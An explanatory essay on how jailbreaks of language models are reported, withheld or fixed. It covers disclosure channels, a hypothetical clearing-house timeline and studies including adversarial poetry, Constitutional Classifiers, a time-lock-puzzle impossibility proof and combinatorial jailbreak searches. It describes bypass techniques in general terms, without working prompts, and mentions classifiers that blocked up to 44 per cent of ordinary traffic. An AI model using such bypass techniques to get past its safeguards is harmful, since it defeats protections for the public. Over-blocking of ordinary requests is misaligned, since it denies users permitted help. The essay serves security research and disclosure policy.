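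One option is to report a jailbreak to CERT/CC. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that these reports enter the system CERT/CC already uses for software. Its experts review them with a team that specialises in AI security, and arrange disclosure with the affected companies if a report warrants it. They can also publish a note for users of the affected products, though a note about a jailbreak would have to be vague.

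No developer is publicly known to be taking reports from FLARE-AI. Staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google advised on its design, and Longpre and colleagues write that several of the organisations they worked with have committed to connecting to it. But Zhu and colleagues describe the site as a demo and name no developer among the few organisations it delivered reports to at launch. For now, it's best understood as a shared form with a working connection to CERT/CC, which may then contact the developers.

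### A jailbreak passes through the clearing house

In a hypothetical case, Ana, a chemist who tests chatbots in her spare time, finds a universal jailbreak that works on models from two companies, Alder and Birch. A clearing house of the kind Barton-Cooper and Gleave want already exists in this example. The example's timings are invented, since their proposal asks only for a "reasonable time to fix".

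On day 0 Ana submits one report. She lists the models and versions, says how many of her 20 attempts succeeded on each, and confirms that she has told nobody else. The clearing house needs to know whether a method is already public, because a public one needs an urgent response. Coordinators told Longpre and colleagues that they rely on this information to set priorities, but of the forms surveyed, only CERT/CC's and Google's asked for it. The staff check Ana's identity and give her a secure way to send the method.

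On day 1 they check that the report isn't a duplicate, then try the method themselves. It works on Alder's model in 14 of 20 attempts and on Birch's in 9. They also try it on other companies' models and find that it works on one from Cedar, which Ana had never used. Lauren McIlvenny, who leads the AI security team at Carnegie Mellon, sees this as the advantage of a coordinator, because a person who spots a problem in one system usually isn't checking everybody else's.

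An outside chemist reads the answers on day 2. She decides that one would save an attacker months of work, so she gives the jailbreak the highest grade. If the answers had only repeated a textbook, the jailbreak would have gone into the ordinary queue.

All three companies and a government agency receive the method at the same hour on day 3, and a 30-day embargo begins. If Alder had heard a week earlier, it might have announced its fix while the other two were still exposed. Alder retrains its classifier by day 6 and shares its training examples through the clearing house, which lets Birch finish on day 8. Ana tests both fixes and finds that a reworded version of the method still gets past Birch's classifier, so Birch needs another week.

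Cedar has a harder problem because it also lets people download its model and can't change their copies. It protects its own chatbot by day 12, but on day 25 it asks for another month. The clearing house refuses because the downloaded copies will be just as vulnerable a month later.

On day 33 the clearing house publishes a notice with a general description of the weakness, its severity grade, and each company's time to fix. It also warns that downloaded copies of Cedar's model remain vulnerable. Ana receives a bounty and public credit, and the prompt stays secret.

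If a stranger had posted the same jailbreak on day 10, the embargo would have lost most of its purpose, but the companies would still have had a week's head start. If Cedar had never replied, the clearing house could have said so in its notice, but it couldn't have forced Cedar to act. Barton-Cooper and Gleave hope that the clearing house's records would eventually give regulators a basis for compulsory deadlines.

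### Who pays, and who grades

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to fund the bounties, so the clearing house would rely on money from the companies it grades. A developer that dislikes its results could threaten to leave. Fixed contributions, agreed in advance and unrelated to the grades, would reduce this pressure, and public money would reduce it further. According to Knight (2026), in *You Can Now Sound the Alarm on AI Behaving Badly*, three members of the US House of Representatives introduced a bill in June 2026 that would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write standards for reporting AI flaws and keep a central database of those flaws.

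Handling reports may be a bigger burden than paying bounties. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI testing company Humane Intelligence, warned Knight that reporting schemes have to manage a flood of reports, many of them trivial, and need credible organisations behind them. Software projects already face this problem. The security inbox of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, went from about nine reports and enquiries a month to roughly 70, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*. The founder of Linux complained that researchers using the same AI tools kept sending his project the same flaws. At a July forum held by the CVE Program (2026), a catalogue of software vulnerabilities, participants said the growing volume was adding work at every stage from checking to repair.

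A clearing house for jailbreaks would probably be flooded with reports too, because a finder can produce many variants of one prompt. Security researchers who tried early versions of FLARE-AI expected this and suggested software that groups reports by meaning. That would help with duplicates, but someone would still have to decide whether an answer about a pathogen is dangerous, and few people are qualified to do so. The US government responded to the flood of software flaws by launching Gold Eagle, a clearing house for them, in July 2026. This suggests that governments will pay for such coordination when the alternative looks worse.

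An independent grader would remove the most obvious conflict of interest, since a developer that boasts of its safeguards has a reason to play down a jailbreak that defeats them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would still let all the leading developers help write the rubric, because they need the developers to accept the result, but a rubric that every company can accept may be lenient. The outside specialists are therefore important, and so is a right of appeal for finders, who have as much reason to exaggerate a jailbreak as the developer has to minimise it.

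### A store of working jailbreaks, and an embargo without a fix

An archive of jailbreaks that nobody has fixed yet would be worth stealing. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge this danger and designed FLARE-AI not to store reports centrally. This protects the website, but recipients still have to store the reports, and each additional recipient is another place a method can leak from.

A full clearing house would have to store jailbreaks, because it has to reproduce each one and check the fixes. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also want it to host shared data for training classifiers. It could reduce the risk of a leak by deleting the harmful answers after grading and by sending each method only to developers whose models it affects. Child-safety experts recommended a similar division to the designers of FLARE-AI, with the detailed evidence going to a specialist authority and a cleaned-up report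 going to everyone else. One break-in at a clearing house could still expose several companies' weaknesses at once. But reporting to each developer separately also carries risk, because it leaves copies in several inboxes that may be no better guarded.

Jailbreaks that nobody can fix are the hardest problem for any embargo. Under Project Zero's rule, a clearing house would have to publish an unfixed CBRN jailbreak when the deadline passed. If it waited for a complete fix instead, the embargo might never end, which would recreate the indefinite NDA.

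Barton-Cooper and Gleave avoid this problem by letting the finder publish only a general description when the deadline passes, even if the developer has fixed nothing. This keeps the developer from hiding the failure indefinitely without giving attackers the method. But a general description can still help a skilled attacker, and other researchers can't use it to verify the result, so they would have to trust the clearing house's tests or ask it for access. For the most dangerous jailbreaks, reporting first therefore means the public never sees the method.

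## The case for withholding the method

The clearing house that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose would keep Ana's prompt secret permanently. Some finders choose to keep their methods secret without such an institution. Like many posters, they doubt that developers can properly fix a jailbreak, but they conclude that without a fix, it will never be safe to publish the method.

### Three things called withholding

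People use "withholding" for three choices. Some finders tell nobody, not even the developer. Others report the method privately and never tell the public anything. Others announce that a jailbreak exists, perhaps naming the models it works on, but keep the method secret. Careful finders often combine a private report with an announcement.

Complete silence is the hardest option to defend, because a developer can't fix a weakness it doesn't know about. The best argument for it is that people who find a jailbreak lose control of their report once they send it. The developer may pass it to a government, which may overreact and take the model away from everyone. This fear gained some basis in June 2026, when Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 under a US government order over a jailbreak that, as Willison notes, Anthropic classed as narrow at most.

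Keeping a report permanently private makes most sense when the method would still be dangerous after any reasonable embargo. Announcing a jailbreak without the method suits finders who think people relying on a model should know it fails, and it can also inform policy. When Davies reported that his team now needed hours instead of minutes to break some models, the public learned, without seeing any prompts, that safeguards were improving.

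### Dangers that outlast an embargo

Project Zero can publish a software flaw after 90 days partly because most vendors have patched it by then. Some jailbreaks may never be patched. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* reports an argument by the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and her colleagues that a filter with less computing power than the model it protects will always leave gaps. Developers want filters to be small and fast, so they design them with less computing power than the model.

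The argument shows only that some vulnerability will always exist. Developers may still fix a particular one, and according to the same article, they seem to patch individual jailbreaks about as quickly as they appear. Someone who finds a jailbreak and wants to keep the method secret forever therefore needs evidence about that method, such as a developer's failed attempts to block it.

Partial fixes are a more common worry. Suppose a developer's fix stops nine out of ten variants of a reported jailbreak. Once somebody publishes the original, an attacker can write 20 variants in an evening. If each has an independent one-in-ten chance of working, the probability that at least one works is about 88 per cent. The developer's monitoring team may lower that probability by closing the attacker's account after the first few failures, but publication still isn't safe.

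When a jailbreak works on an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, keeping the method secret mainly protects services built on the model, such as a homework helper that pupils can type into but can't modify. People who hold a copy of the model don't need a jailbreak, because they can already strip out its safeguards with the kind of tool The New York Times described. The developer can't recall the copies, so a method that works on one will work for as long as somebody keeps that copy, which seems to further strengthen the case for permanent secrecy.

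Posting proof that a jailbreak works is sometimes as dangerous as posting the method. OpenAI's safety report *GPT-5.6*, published with the GPT-5.6 models on 9 July 2026, gives results for 350 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments. The strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 55.5 per cent, while a group of 36 virologists averaged 22.1 per cent. If a finder posted such a model's answer about a pathogen to prove that a jailbreak worked, the answer could help someone who never used the jailbreak. Finders in this position have to withhold the answers as well as the prompt, and some evaluators' publication policies include exceptions for hazardous information.

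### A forum report on Claude 4

In 2025 a post on an internet forum described a jailbreak that worked on several of the latest models from Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. The poster had tested each model with six harmful requests, ten times each, on subjects including explosives, anthrax and defrauding elderly people. Another language model scored the answers from 0 (harmless) to 4 (very harmful). Most of the Claude 4 models and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the most harmful answers, and OpenAI's models were among the least susceptible.

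The author published the subjects of the requests and the scores, withheld the prompts, and sent the technical details privately to the three companies. The stated aim was to make people aware of the risk.

Even without the prompts, the post contained useful information about safeguards. Claude Opus 4 returned nothing to the anthrax requests, so the author had to leave them out of the model's results. The likely explanation is that the jailbreak overcame the model's training to refuse, but Anthropic's safety classifiers blocked the answers. Buyers can learn from this that the classifiers matter, while attackers learn only that anthrax requests are likely to fail.

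The author also admitted that the scoring was probably too harsh on the models, especially Opus 4, where some answers with a score of 4 deserved a 2 or a 3. Readers couldn't correct this because they couldn't see the answers. The post was meant to raise awareness but appears to have drawn no comments, and it is easy to ignore an unknown author who asks strangers to trust a method they can't see.

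### The poetry paper

Icaro Lab in Italy easily drew attention with *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2025), which tested 20 hand-written poems on 25 models from nine companies. Three of those models also judged the answers, and people checked a sample. The poems produced unsafe answers 62 per cent of the time overall, ranging from none for OpenAI's GPT-5 nano to all 20 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the team automatically turned 1,200 standard test requests into poems, the share of unsafe answers rose from 8 to 43 per cent.

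The team published the general technique, the results for every model and one harmless sample about baking a cake, but withheld the working poems. According to Particle News' *Poetic prompts jailbreak AI models in 62% of tests, researchers report*, only Anthropic acknowledged the team's messages before publication. Google DeepMind said it was updating its filters.

The researchers told *WIRED*, in an article that the AI Incident Database reproduces, that the verse was too dangerous to share. They said they were being cautious because the technique was "probably easier than one might think". If the technique is that easy, announcing it by name, as the paper's title does, gives away most of the method.

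Other researchers soon took up the idea. By December 2025, the preprint *Adversarial versification in portuguese as a jailbreak operator in LLMs* (2025) had applied it to Portuguese, which the Italian team hadn't tested. It repeated a remark from *The Guardian* that anyone able to write simple verse could use the technique. An attacker could have read the same description. The secrecy may even have helped to spread the idea by giving journalists a headline. Landymore returned to the study in *AI Researchers Say They’ve Invented Incantations Too Dangerous to Release*, a month after his publication had first covered it.

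The team can reply that the hand-written poems it withheld were valuable. They did better than the automated ones, though the two sets contained different requests, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable. The team can also say that the companies that hadn't answered its messages could read the paper. If it had described its work as vaguely as the forum author did, neither imitators nor those companies would have had anything to follow. Particle News reports that the team also planned a public poetry contest to test models' defences further. The contest would invite people to write the kind of poems the team withheld.

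### Universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 Sol

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) works much more closely with developers. OpenAI let it test GPT-5.6 Sol before release. According to the security vendor Penligent, which summarises OpenAI's safety report, AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing, some of them within hours. OpenAI blocked the ones AISI reported, and AISI expected more to turn up. The public learned that the jailbreaks existed and roughly how hard they were to find, but only OpenAI received the methods.

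AISI's decision to withhold the method is understandable, because a working universal jailbreak might give anyone with an account much of GPT-5.6 Sol's ability to attack computer networks. OpenAI reports that in AISI's tests, the model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for the previous model. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, poorly defended networks once inside, but cautioned that real networks are larger and more complicated.

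The arrangement leaves the developer to tell the public about its own failure. AISI has published articles on GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, but its list of posts up to late October 2026 contains none on the safeguards of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI did disclose the finding, which counts against the suspicion that companies will hide anything they learn in private. But it chose the wording and put the finding in a long technical document that few customers will read. If a contract also forbids the testers to speak, nobody can correct a misleading account.

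Telling nobody about a jailbreak makes this problem worse. Willison noted in June 2026 that Anthropic was still claiming that nobody had found a universal jailbreak against its Claude Mythos model. Such a claim is reliable only if people who find jailbreaks report them. A developer can make it honestly while several people keep working methods to themselves.

### Pliny's unreleased jailbreak

Pliny the Liberator, who had built his reputation on posting jailbreaks, announced on 24 July 2026 that he had a universal one he considered nearly unpatchable. He said he wouldn't release it yet because he feared more bans on models. No one is known to have independently confirmed his claim, and he is not known to have released the method since. It is unclear whether he told any developer about it.

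By then the restrictions on Fable 5 had ended. But the US government had also limited access to GPT-5.6, as the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* recounts, so it was reasonable to fear another ban. He may have felt partly responsible for the last one. *One jailbreak made headlines we already had 11*, from 0DIN, a network that pays for jailbreaks, blames the Fable 5 order on a viral post he wrote, but Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* attributes it to a report by researchers at Amazon.

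Pliny withheld his method because he worried that a government would take models away, whereas the forum author and the poetry team worried about people using theirs. His reason fits his belief that restricting models restricts people. If he stopped expecting bans, he would have no stated reason to withhold the method, even if it were still as dangerous.

Announcing a jailbreak is an odd way to prevent an official overreaction, because an official who hears of a nearly unpatchable universal jailbreak may be just as alarmed as one who sees it, and will have less information to judge it by. Anthropic could answer the Amazon report because it had the details. It tested other models and found that several less capable ones, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, could identify the same software flaws. Nobody can offer similar reassurance about a method that only Pliny has seen. Complete silence would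 have given the government less reason to act, so he presumably had some other reason for announcing the jailbreak, such as getting credit or warning developers.

Pliny's use of the word "unpatchable" also deserves caution, because only the developer can find out, by trying, whether a working jailbreak can be blocked. He had said much the same of his earlier jailbreaks, but Anthropic's classifiers seem to have stopped the published version of one of them.

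### Checking a claim without the method

With a withheld method, outsiders can check only what the finder chooses to show them.

Publishing detailed results without the method can still be useful, because readers can check them for inconsistencies. The poetry paper's abstract reports a rise in unsafe answers of up to 18 times, while its introduction puts the maximum at three. Its tables support the larger figure, since one model from the Chinese developer Qwen went from about 3 per cent to 55 per cent. According to the text, Anthropic's models failed on 45 to 55 per cent of the hand-written poems, but the corresponding table shows 10 to 45 per cent. Bisconti and colleagues published enough detail for readers to find these errors, but readers can't rerun the 20 poems to check the results themselves.

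Publishing examples doesn't always settle whether a jailbreak is real. In June 2026, Pliny claimed to have "liberated" Fable 5, a claim that SecurityWeek covered, and posted examples of the model's output. Anthropic replied that the examples didn't prove a real jailbreak of its core safeguards, according to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*. The two sides disagreed about what counts as a jailbreak, and more examples of the same kind wouldn't have resolved that.

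The best answer is for a trusted, independent laboratory to test the method in confidence, much as the clearing house tested Ana's, and then publish the success rate, the models it tested and the date. The public would have better evidence than the finder's word, and attackers would gain very little.

AISI's work with developers comes close to this, but its experience with GPT-5.5 shows one way the arrangement can fail. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI needed six hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request in the test. OpenAI updated its safeguards several times in response, but AISI couldn't verify the final version because the one it received was wrongly configured. AISI therefore couldn't confirm that the jailbreak had been fixed, which is what customers most needed to know. Because it relies on developers'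 voluntary cooperation, it can't insist on another attempt.

Pliny would also need a referee he trusted. AISI is part of a government, and he was withholding the method because of what governments might do with it. A non-profit such as FAR.AI, or the proposed clearing house, might suit him better if it promised not to pass the method on. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave want their clearing house to notify government bodies, so a finder who shared his fears might refuse to use it.

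Finders who only want to show that they were first can take the simpler step of publishing a hash of the prompt, as defenders do with malware, and revealing the prompt later so that anyone can check that the two match. This would prove that the finder had that exact text when the hash was published, but not that the text had ever worked.

### How long secrecy lasts

A finder who withholds a jailbreak may not be the only person who has it. The forum post *From safety research prompt to cross model universal* describes a jailbreak found during work on a safety project. Making it reliable on one model took two or three hours, and confirming that it worked on three of four leading models took about three days. The post also reports that Pliny had independently developed a jailbreak. 0DIN claims it already had 11 working jailbreaks for Fable 5 when Anthropic suspended access. The company sells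 tools for this sort of testing, so the number also promotes its business, but it suggests exclusive methods are rarer than their finders suppose.

This objection is strongest against keeping a method from the developer, because that protects nobody if other people can find the jailbreak in an afternoon. It is much weaker against keeping the method from the public. A capable criminal group could match six hours of work by AISI's specialists, but most people who could copy a prompt from X could not. Withholding the method stops those people even if it doesn't stop experts.

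Withholding the method also protects people for only a limited time, at least from cyberattacks. AISI found in July 2026 that recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months. Once an attacker can download a model with the same abilities and strip out its safeguards, keeping a closed model's jailbreak secret no longer protects much. Withholding a cyber jailbreak therefore probably protects people for only months, and the finder could set a date to reconsider. AISI's comparison doesn't cover biology, so it can't be used to set a similar date for a jailbreak that gets help with a pathogen.

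## Whether a reported jailbreak can be fixed

Pliny calls his unreleased jailbreak nearly unpatchable, while Barton-Cooper and Gleave think developers can usually fix a jailbreak once they hear of it. Whether to post, report or withhold a jailbreak depends heavily on who is closer to the truth. Part of their disagreement is over what counts as a fix, because developers can respond to a report in several ways, and some responses stop far more attacks than others.

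### What a developer can do with a report

The fastest response is to block the exact input. The company behind the homework helper could add a pupil's sentence to a blocklist almost at once, and hardly any innocent pupil would type it by chance. But a pupil who changes a few words gets past the list. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) expected exact copies of public prompts to work poorly because developers often block them, so they adapted the prompts before testing them for *AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI's comparison of leading models.

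The next option is to retrain a safety classifier. The developer has a language model write many variants of the reported jailbreak, mixes them with harmless requests, and trains the classifier to tell the two apart. This can stop rewordings that nobody has tried yet. The classifier may also block harmless requests, at a rate that varies widely between versions. One version of Anthropic's classifiers blocked 44 per cent of ordinary traffic, and another blocked 0.05 per cent.

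Developers rarely publish how long such retraining takes. OpenAI says it fixed one set of reported attacks on its ChatGPT Agent within one business day. Those attacks combined ordinary software bugs with agent hijacking, so they aren't a good guide to how long it takes to fix a jailbreak.

Retraining the model is slower and more expensive. Quanta Magazine explains that developers would struggle to remove every dangerous idea from training data that covers nearly the whole internet, and that adjusting a finished model is delicate. The gain may also be small. When Anthropic replayed a sample of attacks from its bug bounty, refusal training lowered their success rate only from about 16 to 14 per cent, whereas adding classifiers lowered it to 0.5 per cent. The starting rate was low, probably because many attackers had changed the meaning of the questions to get them through.

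Finally, the developer can restrict access. Closing an account or withdrawing a model is quick, but lasting vetted access takes longer to set up because somebody has to check the users. Restricting access is the only response that also stops jailbreaks the developer hasn't heard of, because it keeps attackers from using the model at all. It also disrupts other users the most, since nobody can use a withdrawn model for harmless requests. Developers can combine these measures, as Anthropic did when it added a classifier before making Claude Fable 5 available again.

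### Blocking a class of jailbreaks from one example

The idea that one report can stop a whole class of jailbreaks goes back to an experiment in *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024). Attackers had broken some promising defences within hours of their release, so the team gave up on building a perfect one and asked how well a developer could do by watching for new jailbreaks and reacting quickly.

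The researchers studied six published jailbreak strategies and three models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, each with a classifier screening its inputs. From as few as one successful example of each strategy, they had a language model write about 1,000 imitations aimed at other harmful requests, and used these to adapt five defences. They tested each defence on new attacks of the same kind and on altered versions it had never seen, since real attackers change their methods.

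Retraining the classifier worked best. It cut the success rate by 99.6 per cent for attacks of the same kind and by 93.6 per cent for altered versions. Filters that looked for patterns in the text did well against attacks of the same kind but much worse against altered versions. The retrained classifier let through 1.3 per cent of attacks overall with the imitations and 12 per cent without them.

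All five defences refused more harmless requests than before, though the increase was slight for the retrained classifier. Peng and colleagues caution that this result may make the classifier look better than it is, because retraining also exposed it to the kind of harmless conversation they used in the test.

Bargury argues that prompt injection can't be fixed because an attacker can replace a blocked prompt with another that works just as well. For jailbreaks, this experiment suggests that the replacement usually has to differ in more than its wording. But the researchers measured how many examples a defender needs, not how much time, and they tested known strategies on models from 2024. They also assumed the developer would find out about a successful attack, which is what a private report is for. They warned that a quick response isn't enough where a single answer could cause serious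 harm, because the attacker would already have the answer.

### Two months of attacks on a prototype

*Constitutional Classifiers* describes a system that Anthropic put through a much harder test. The system starts from a written list of what the model may and may not discuss, which the company calls a constitution. The list allows recipes for mustard, for example, but not for mustard gas. A language model uses it to write thousands of sample questions and answers, and other programs translate these or rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks. Anthropic trains two classifiers on these examples. One screens the user's question, and the other checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it midway. If a new danger appears, Anthropic can amend the list and generate new examples.

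Before the public challenge of February 2025, Anthropic ran a private bug bounty on a prototype. It invited 405 people, and 183 actively took part over two months. They could earn up to $15,000 for getting the prototype to answer ten questions about CBRN weapons. Anthropic estimates that they spent about 4,720 hours in total, plausibly between 3,242 and 7,417.

An answer counted if it contained at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. None of the 113 reports met this standard for all ten questions, though nine met it for more than six. When Anthropic required the full detail, no report succeeded on more than five. Many of the best reports scored well because of weaknesses in the automated grading, and their answers would have been less useful to an attacker than their scores suggest.

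One report looked like a universal jailbreak at first. Anthropic traced it to an ordinary, fixable programming bug that let the model keep writing briefly after the classifier had flagged a problem.

The prototype refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic, too much for practical use. Anthropic then built an improved version that raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points, a difference that was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and added 23.7 per cent to the cost of running the model. This version did well against 10,000 automatically generated attacks, but the bounty hunters never tested it. Their two months of failed attempts were all against the prototype.

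### Five days in public

The public challenge, in which Pliny declined to compete for the prizes, used eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* page, there were 339 participants. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. One of them, the team of Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova, used a universal jailbreak, and another used a jailbreak that was borderline universal. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

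Both sides can use this result. The classifiers held for longer than most defences do, but participants broke them within a week. Anthropic deliberately left the classifiers unchanged throughout the challenge. In normal operation, it could have investigated people who repeatedly triggered them and retrained them on what it found. Participants also had an automated grader to check whether their answers were good enough, whereas someone trying to make a weapon would have to test the answers in a laboratory.

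A defence that sometimes fails can still make a long project much harder. Suppose a weapon takes ten steps, and an attacker has a 60 per cent chance of getting the detailed answer needed for each. The chance of getting all ten is about 0.6 per cent. Anthropic's researchers made a similar calculation, which they called illustrative because real steps differ in difficulty and aren't independent. This is also why they worry so much about universal jailbreaks, which would supply all ten answers at once.

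After the challenge, Anthropic (2025) offered another bounty, worth up to $25,000, on an updated system. From 22 May it also accepted reports of universal jailbreaks seen on public forums, if the jailbreaks produced information about biological threats. A posted jailbreak can therefore lead to the same kind of fix as a reported one.

### The redesign of 2026

Further testing found two classes of attack that the 2025 design handled badly. One problem was that the classifier checking the answers had no access to the questions. Anthropic could have trained it on more examples, but *Constitutional Classifiers++*, published in January 2026, describes a new design in which a single classifier checks the question and answer together.

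That version took more compute to run, so the researchers next put a lightweight classifier in front of it to pick out suspicious conversations. In the final version, the first check monitors the guarded model's internal activity while the model writes, which takes almost no extra compute. It sends about 5.5 per cent of traffic for closer inspection.

| System | Serious jailbreaks found | Attempts | Ordinary traffic refused | Running cost (2025 design = 100) |
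|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, retested | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Question and answer together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| With a cheap first check | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final version | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

A "serious" jailbreak here is one that got the model to answer more than five of the eight test questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model gave. Four of the serious jailbreaks found in the 2025 design got answers to all eight, and took an average of 27 hours to find. One such jailbreak was found in the first redesign, after 100 hours, and none was found in the final version in about 1,736 hours of attempts.

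The reduction in computation is large, but the evidence on security rests on a small number of jailbreaks. At the 2025 design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about four serious jailbreaks, so finding only one is encouraging but could partly be luck. Finding few jailbreaks in a bounty also doesn't prove that a system is secure. No participant found a universal jailbreak for the version with the lightweight first check, but expert testers outside the programme did, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

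Anthropic compares the final version's refusal rate of 0.05 per cent with the 0.38 per cent it reported in 2025. But when Anthropic retested the older design, its refusal rate was only 0.073 per cent, so most of the improvement didn't come from the redesign.

A successful jailbreak may also make the model's answers worse. Two of the attacks on the older design lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions from 74 per cent to 32 and 49 per cent. This is somewhat reassuring, but it may not last, since Timm and colleagues cite newer research in which the drop in performance disappears as models become more capable.

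UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reports another attack on such classifiers. AISI disclosed the attack to Anthropic and OpenAI before publication, and both companies took measures against it. However, AISI doubts that better classifiers alone will be enough and recommends looking for suspicious patterns across many conversations.

### What the impossibility theorem proves

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove a theorem about a filter that reads each prompt and decides whether to pass it to a model. The filter has to run significantly faster than the model. It can't examine the model's inner workings, though its makers can send the model prompts and study the replies. Quanta's December 2025 headline about the result, that AI protections "will always have holes", is broader than the theorem.

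They prove that for any sufficiently varied supply of harmless prompts, there can be a model and a supply of harmful prompts that no such filter can distinguish from the harmless ones.

The proof uses time-lock puzzles, a cryptographic idea from 1996. Anyone can quickly lock a message in one, but opening it is supposed to require a set amount of computation, with no shortcut. A model with enough computing time can open the puzzle and follow the instruction inside, but a filter that must decide sooner can't read it. The theorem therefore assumes that secure time-lock puzzles exist, which cryptographers generally believe but haven't proved.

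Its assumption that the filter is weaker than the model is realistic. A developer with a filter as powerful as the model would have to pay for both, and would also need a way to make sure the filter itself worked as intended.

The theorem is that a vulnerable model can exist. Ball and colleagues prove it by constructing one, which they admit may behave in a contrived way. They don't show that Claude or Gemini is such a model, or how long an attacker would need to find a suitable prompt. They also don't show that developers can't block a jailbreak once they know of it.

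They reply that contrived flaws often become real ones. In 2016 thieves took more than $60 million from contracts on the Ethereum cryptocurrency network by exploiting a flaw that people had regarded as a theoretical curiosity. Quanta also describes an October 2025 experiment in which Jaiden Fairoze and colleagues used a much simpler puzzle to get forbidden requests past the filters of Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. So the gap in computing power matters in practice, even if the theorem doesn't establish how much.

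A second result covers filters that read the model's answers, even filters more powerful than the model. But it applies where harm is hard to recognise, for example in a complicated business plan that quietly excludes certain customers. The researchers accept that a filter is easy to build when harm is easy to recognise. Plain instructions for making a nerve agent are much closer to the easy case, though an attacker will try to get them in a disguised form.

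The first theorem doesn't apply to Anthropic's final 2026 system because that system reads the model's internal activity. This design is consistent with the researchers' advice that an external filter isn't enough, but the theorem doesn't show that reading internal activity is sufficient.

### Hundreds of jailbreaks from 67 parts

FAR.AI's figures seem to be more direct evidence that jailbreaks never run out. Timm and colleagues collected 67 building blocks, mostly from public papers, code and forums. A program combined these at random into 1,000 candidate jailbreaks, and an experienced tester put together another 500. A candidate counted as universal if it worked on at least 75 per cent of the 72 harmful requests in any one of five fields: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives and cyber.

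The random candidates included 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. When the team counted jailbreaks from the expert's set, the numbers rose to 385 and 231. Finding one by random search cost an estimated $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. None of the 1,500 candidates was universal for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

A developer might stop hundreds of jailbreaks at once by strengthening a few weak points, because the 385 combinations use the same parts and aren't all separate problems. The expert's candidates and the random ones succeeded in much the same places, which the researchers interpret as evidence that both exploited the same weak points. A developer could never finish blocking combinations one by one, since the building blocks allow more than 100 million.

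According to FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), every weakness in the test belongs to a known class that already has a defence. This is plausible, since two models resisted all the candidate jailbreaks. But progress in one field doesn't guarantee progress in others. The expert's set contained ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but the newer model did no better in the other four fields, and worse in some.

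Claude and GPT may still have jailbreaks to find, despite their zeros in FAR.AI's tests. FAR.AI left out methods that adjust an attack according to the model's replies, and AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 Sol. Davies, whose team at AISI has worked with OpenAI and Anthropic on finding and fixing such attacks, expects attackers to become more sophisticated as defences improve. Finding a new jailbreak in the best-defended models has become more expensive. With FAR.AI's method, it would probably cost an attacker more than $14,000, if the method could find one at all.

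### Google's case against a reporting programme

Google says it does not run a disclosure programme for jailbreaks because fixing them takes long-term work. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that a few examples can be enough to fix one.

The two statements are partly about different things. Peng and colleagues' experiment supports the reply, since one example of each strategy was enough to stop most variants. But Timm and colleagues, who include Gleave, attribute the strongest safeguards to more than a year of repeated testing and improvement, which sounds much like Google's long-term effort. Barton-Cooper and Gleave give no figures for how many reported jailbreaks stay fixed, so their "usually" is a judgement from experience.

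Google's conclusion is harder to defend, because a long-term effort to remove a weakness is no reason to turn down reports of methods that exploit it. Anthropic improved its classifiers partly by paying outsiders to attack them. Google instead relies on feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these and found that a user can flag an answer but has nowhere to describe the method that produced it. Google may therefore learn that something went wrong without getting the information it needs to prevent it from happening again.

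### Inputs, methods and weaknesses

A developer who announces a fix may have fixed a single input, a method or the underlying weakness. If it blocks one of Icaro Lab's 20 poems, it has fixed an input. If it trains its classifier to recognise harmful requests written in verse, including poems the classifier wasn't trained on, it has fixed a method. To fix the weakness, it would have to make the model judge a request equally well in any style, whether verse, legal prose or one nobody has thought of yet. A finder can get some idea of which the developer has fixed by trying reworded versions, as Ana did with Birch's classifier.

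When the developer has blocked only the reported prompt, the finder should treat the jailbreak as unfixed. If it just makes a chatbot swear, the finder may as well post it, because a longer embargo won't achieve much. If it helps with weapons, publishing the prompt would give attackers a pattern to vary, so the finder should keep it private and, after an agreed date, tell the public that the developer has blocked only one wording.

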